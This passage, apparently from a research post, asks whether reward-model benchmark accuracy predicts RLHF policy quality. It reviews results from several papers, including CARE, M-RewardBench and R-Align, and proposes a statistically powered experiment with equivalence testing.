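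The choice of reward model can still affect the trained policy. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) describes a similar experiment with 17 reward models and the same starting policy, but a different algorithm. Accuracy on M-RewardBench, a multilingual version of RewardBench, explained less than 10% of the variance in policy scores. Accuracy on CARE, a benchmark of cultural knowledge, explained more than 60%. Seventeen policies were enough to reveal a strong relation when the benchmark suited the task, but too few to dismiss M-RewardBench, since a correlation that explains 10% of the variance has a confidence interval from −0.19 to 0.69.

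*R-Align* (2026) reports a similar result for judges that write out their reasoning. Their accuracies on HelpSteer3 all lay between 73 and 76% and correlated at 0.37 with policy results, while a score that also checked the reasoning behind each verdict correlated at 0.95. Ma and colleagues also report that their benchmark of personal preferences predicts policy quality better than other benchmarks, but with six reward models a correlation has to exceed 0.81 to be significant. All three papers introduced the measure that performed best in their own comparisons, so an independent test would be useful.

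### An experiment that could separate them

If a difference of ten accuracy points corresponds to half a point in policy score, a difference of one accuracy point corresponds to 0.05. With a standard deviation of 0.76 between repeated runs, detecting a difference that small between two recipes would take about 3,700 policies per recipe, which is impractical.

A better design would create reward models with known, widely spaced accuracies and estimate the slope of policy score against accuracy. For example, a group could train reward models from the same base model as the policy, varying the amount of training data to produce two accuracy levels ten points apart. Detecting a half-point difference in policy score between the levels would take about 37 policies per level, each trained with its own separately seeded reward model. Intermediate levels would show whether the benefit of higher accuracy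 flattens out, as the PPO results suggest, but six evenly spaced levels would need about 26 policies each, or 156 in all.

The group would have to fix the number of training steps and the drift penalty in advance, and evaluate the final checkpoint instead of the best one. It should record the reward variance on the starting policy's responses, since a change in training data could alter both variance and accuracy. With little extra compute, it could also run best-of-16 sampling with the same reward models to check whether the accuracy differences affect selection at all.

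Before training, the group should also choose the smallest policy gain worth having and use it as the limit in an equivalence test. Passing the test would mean the accuracy gap doesn't matter for this use, while a clear gain beyond the limit would mean earlier experiments were too small to detect the effect.
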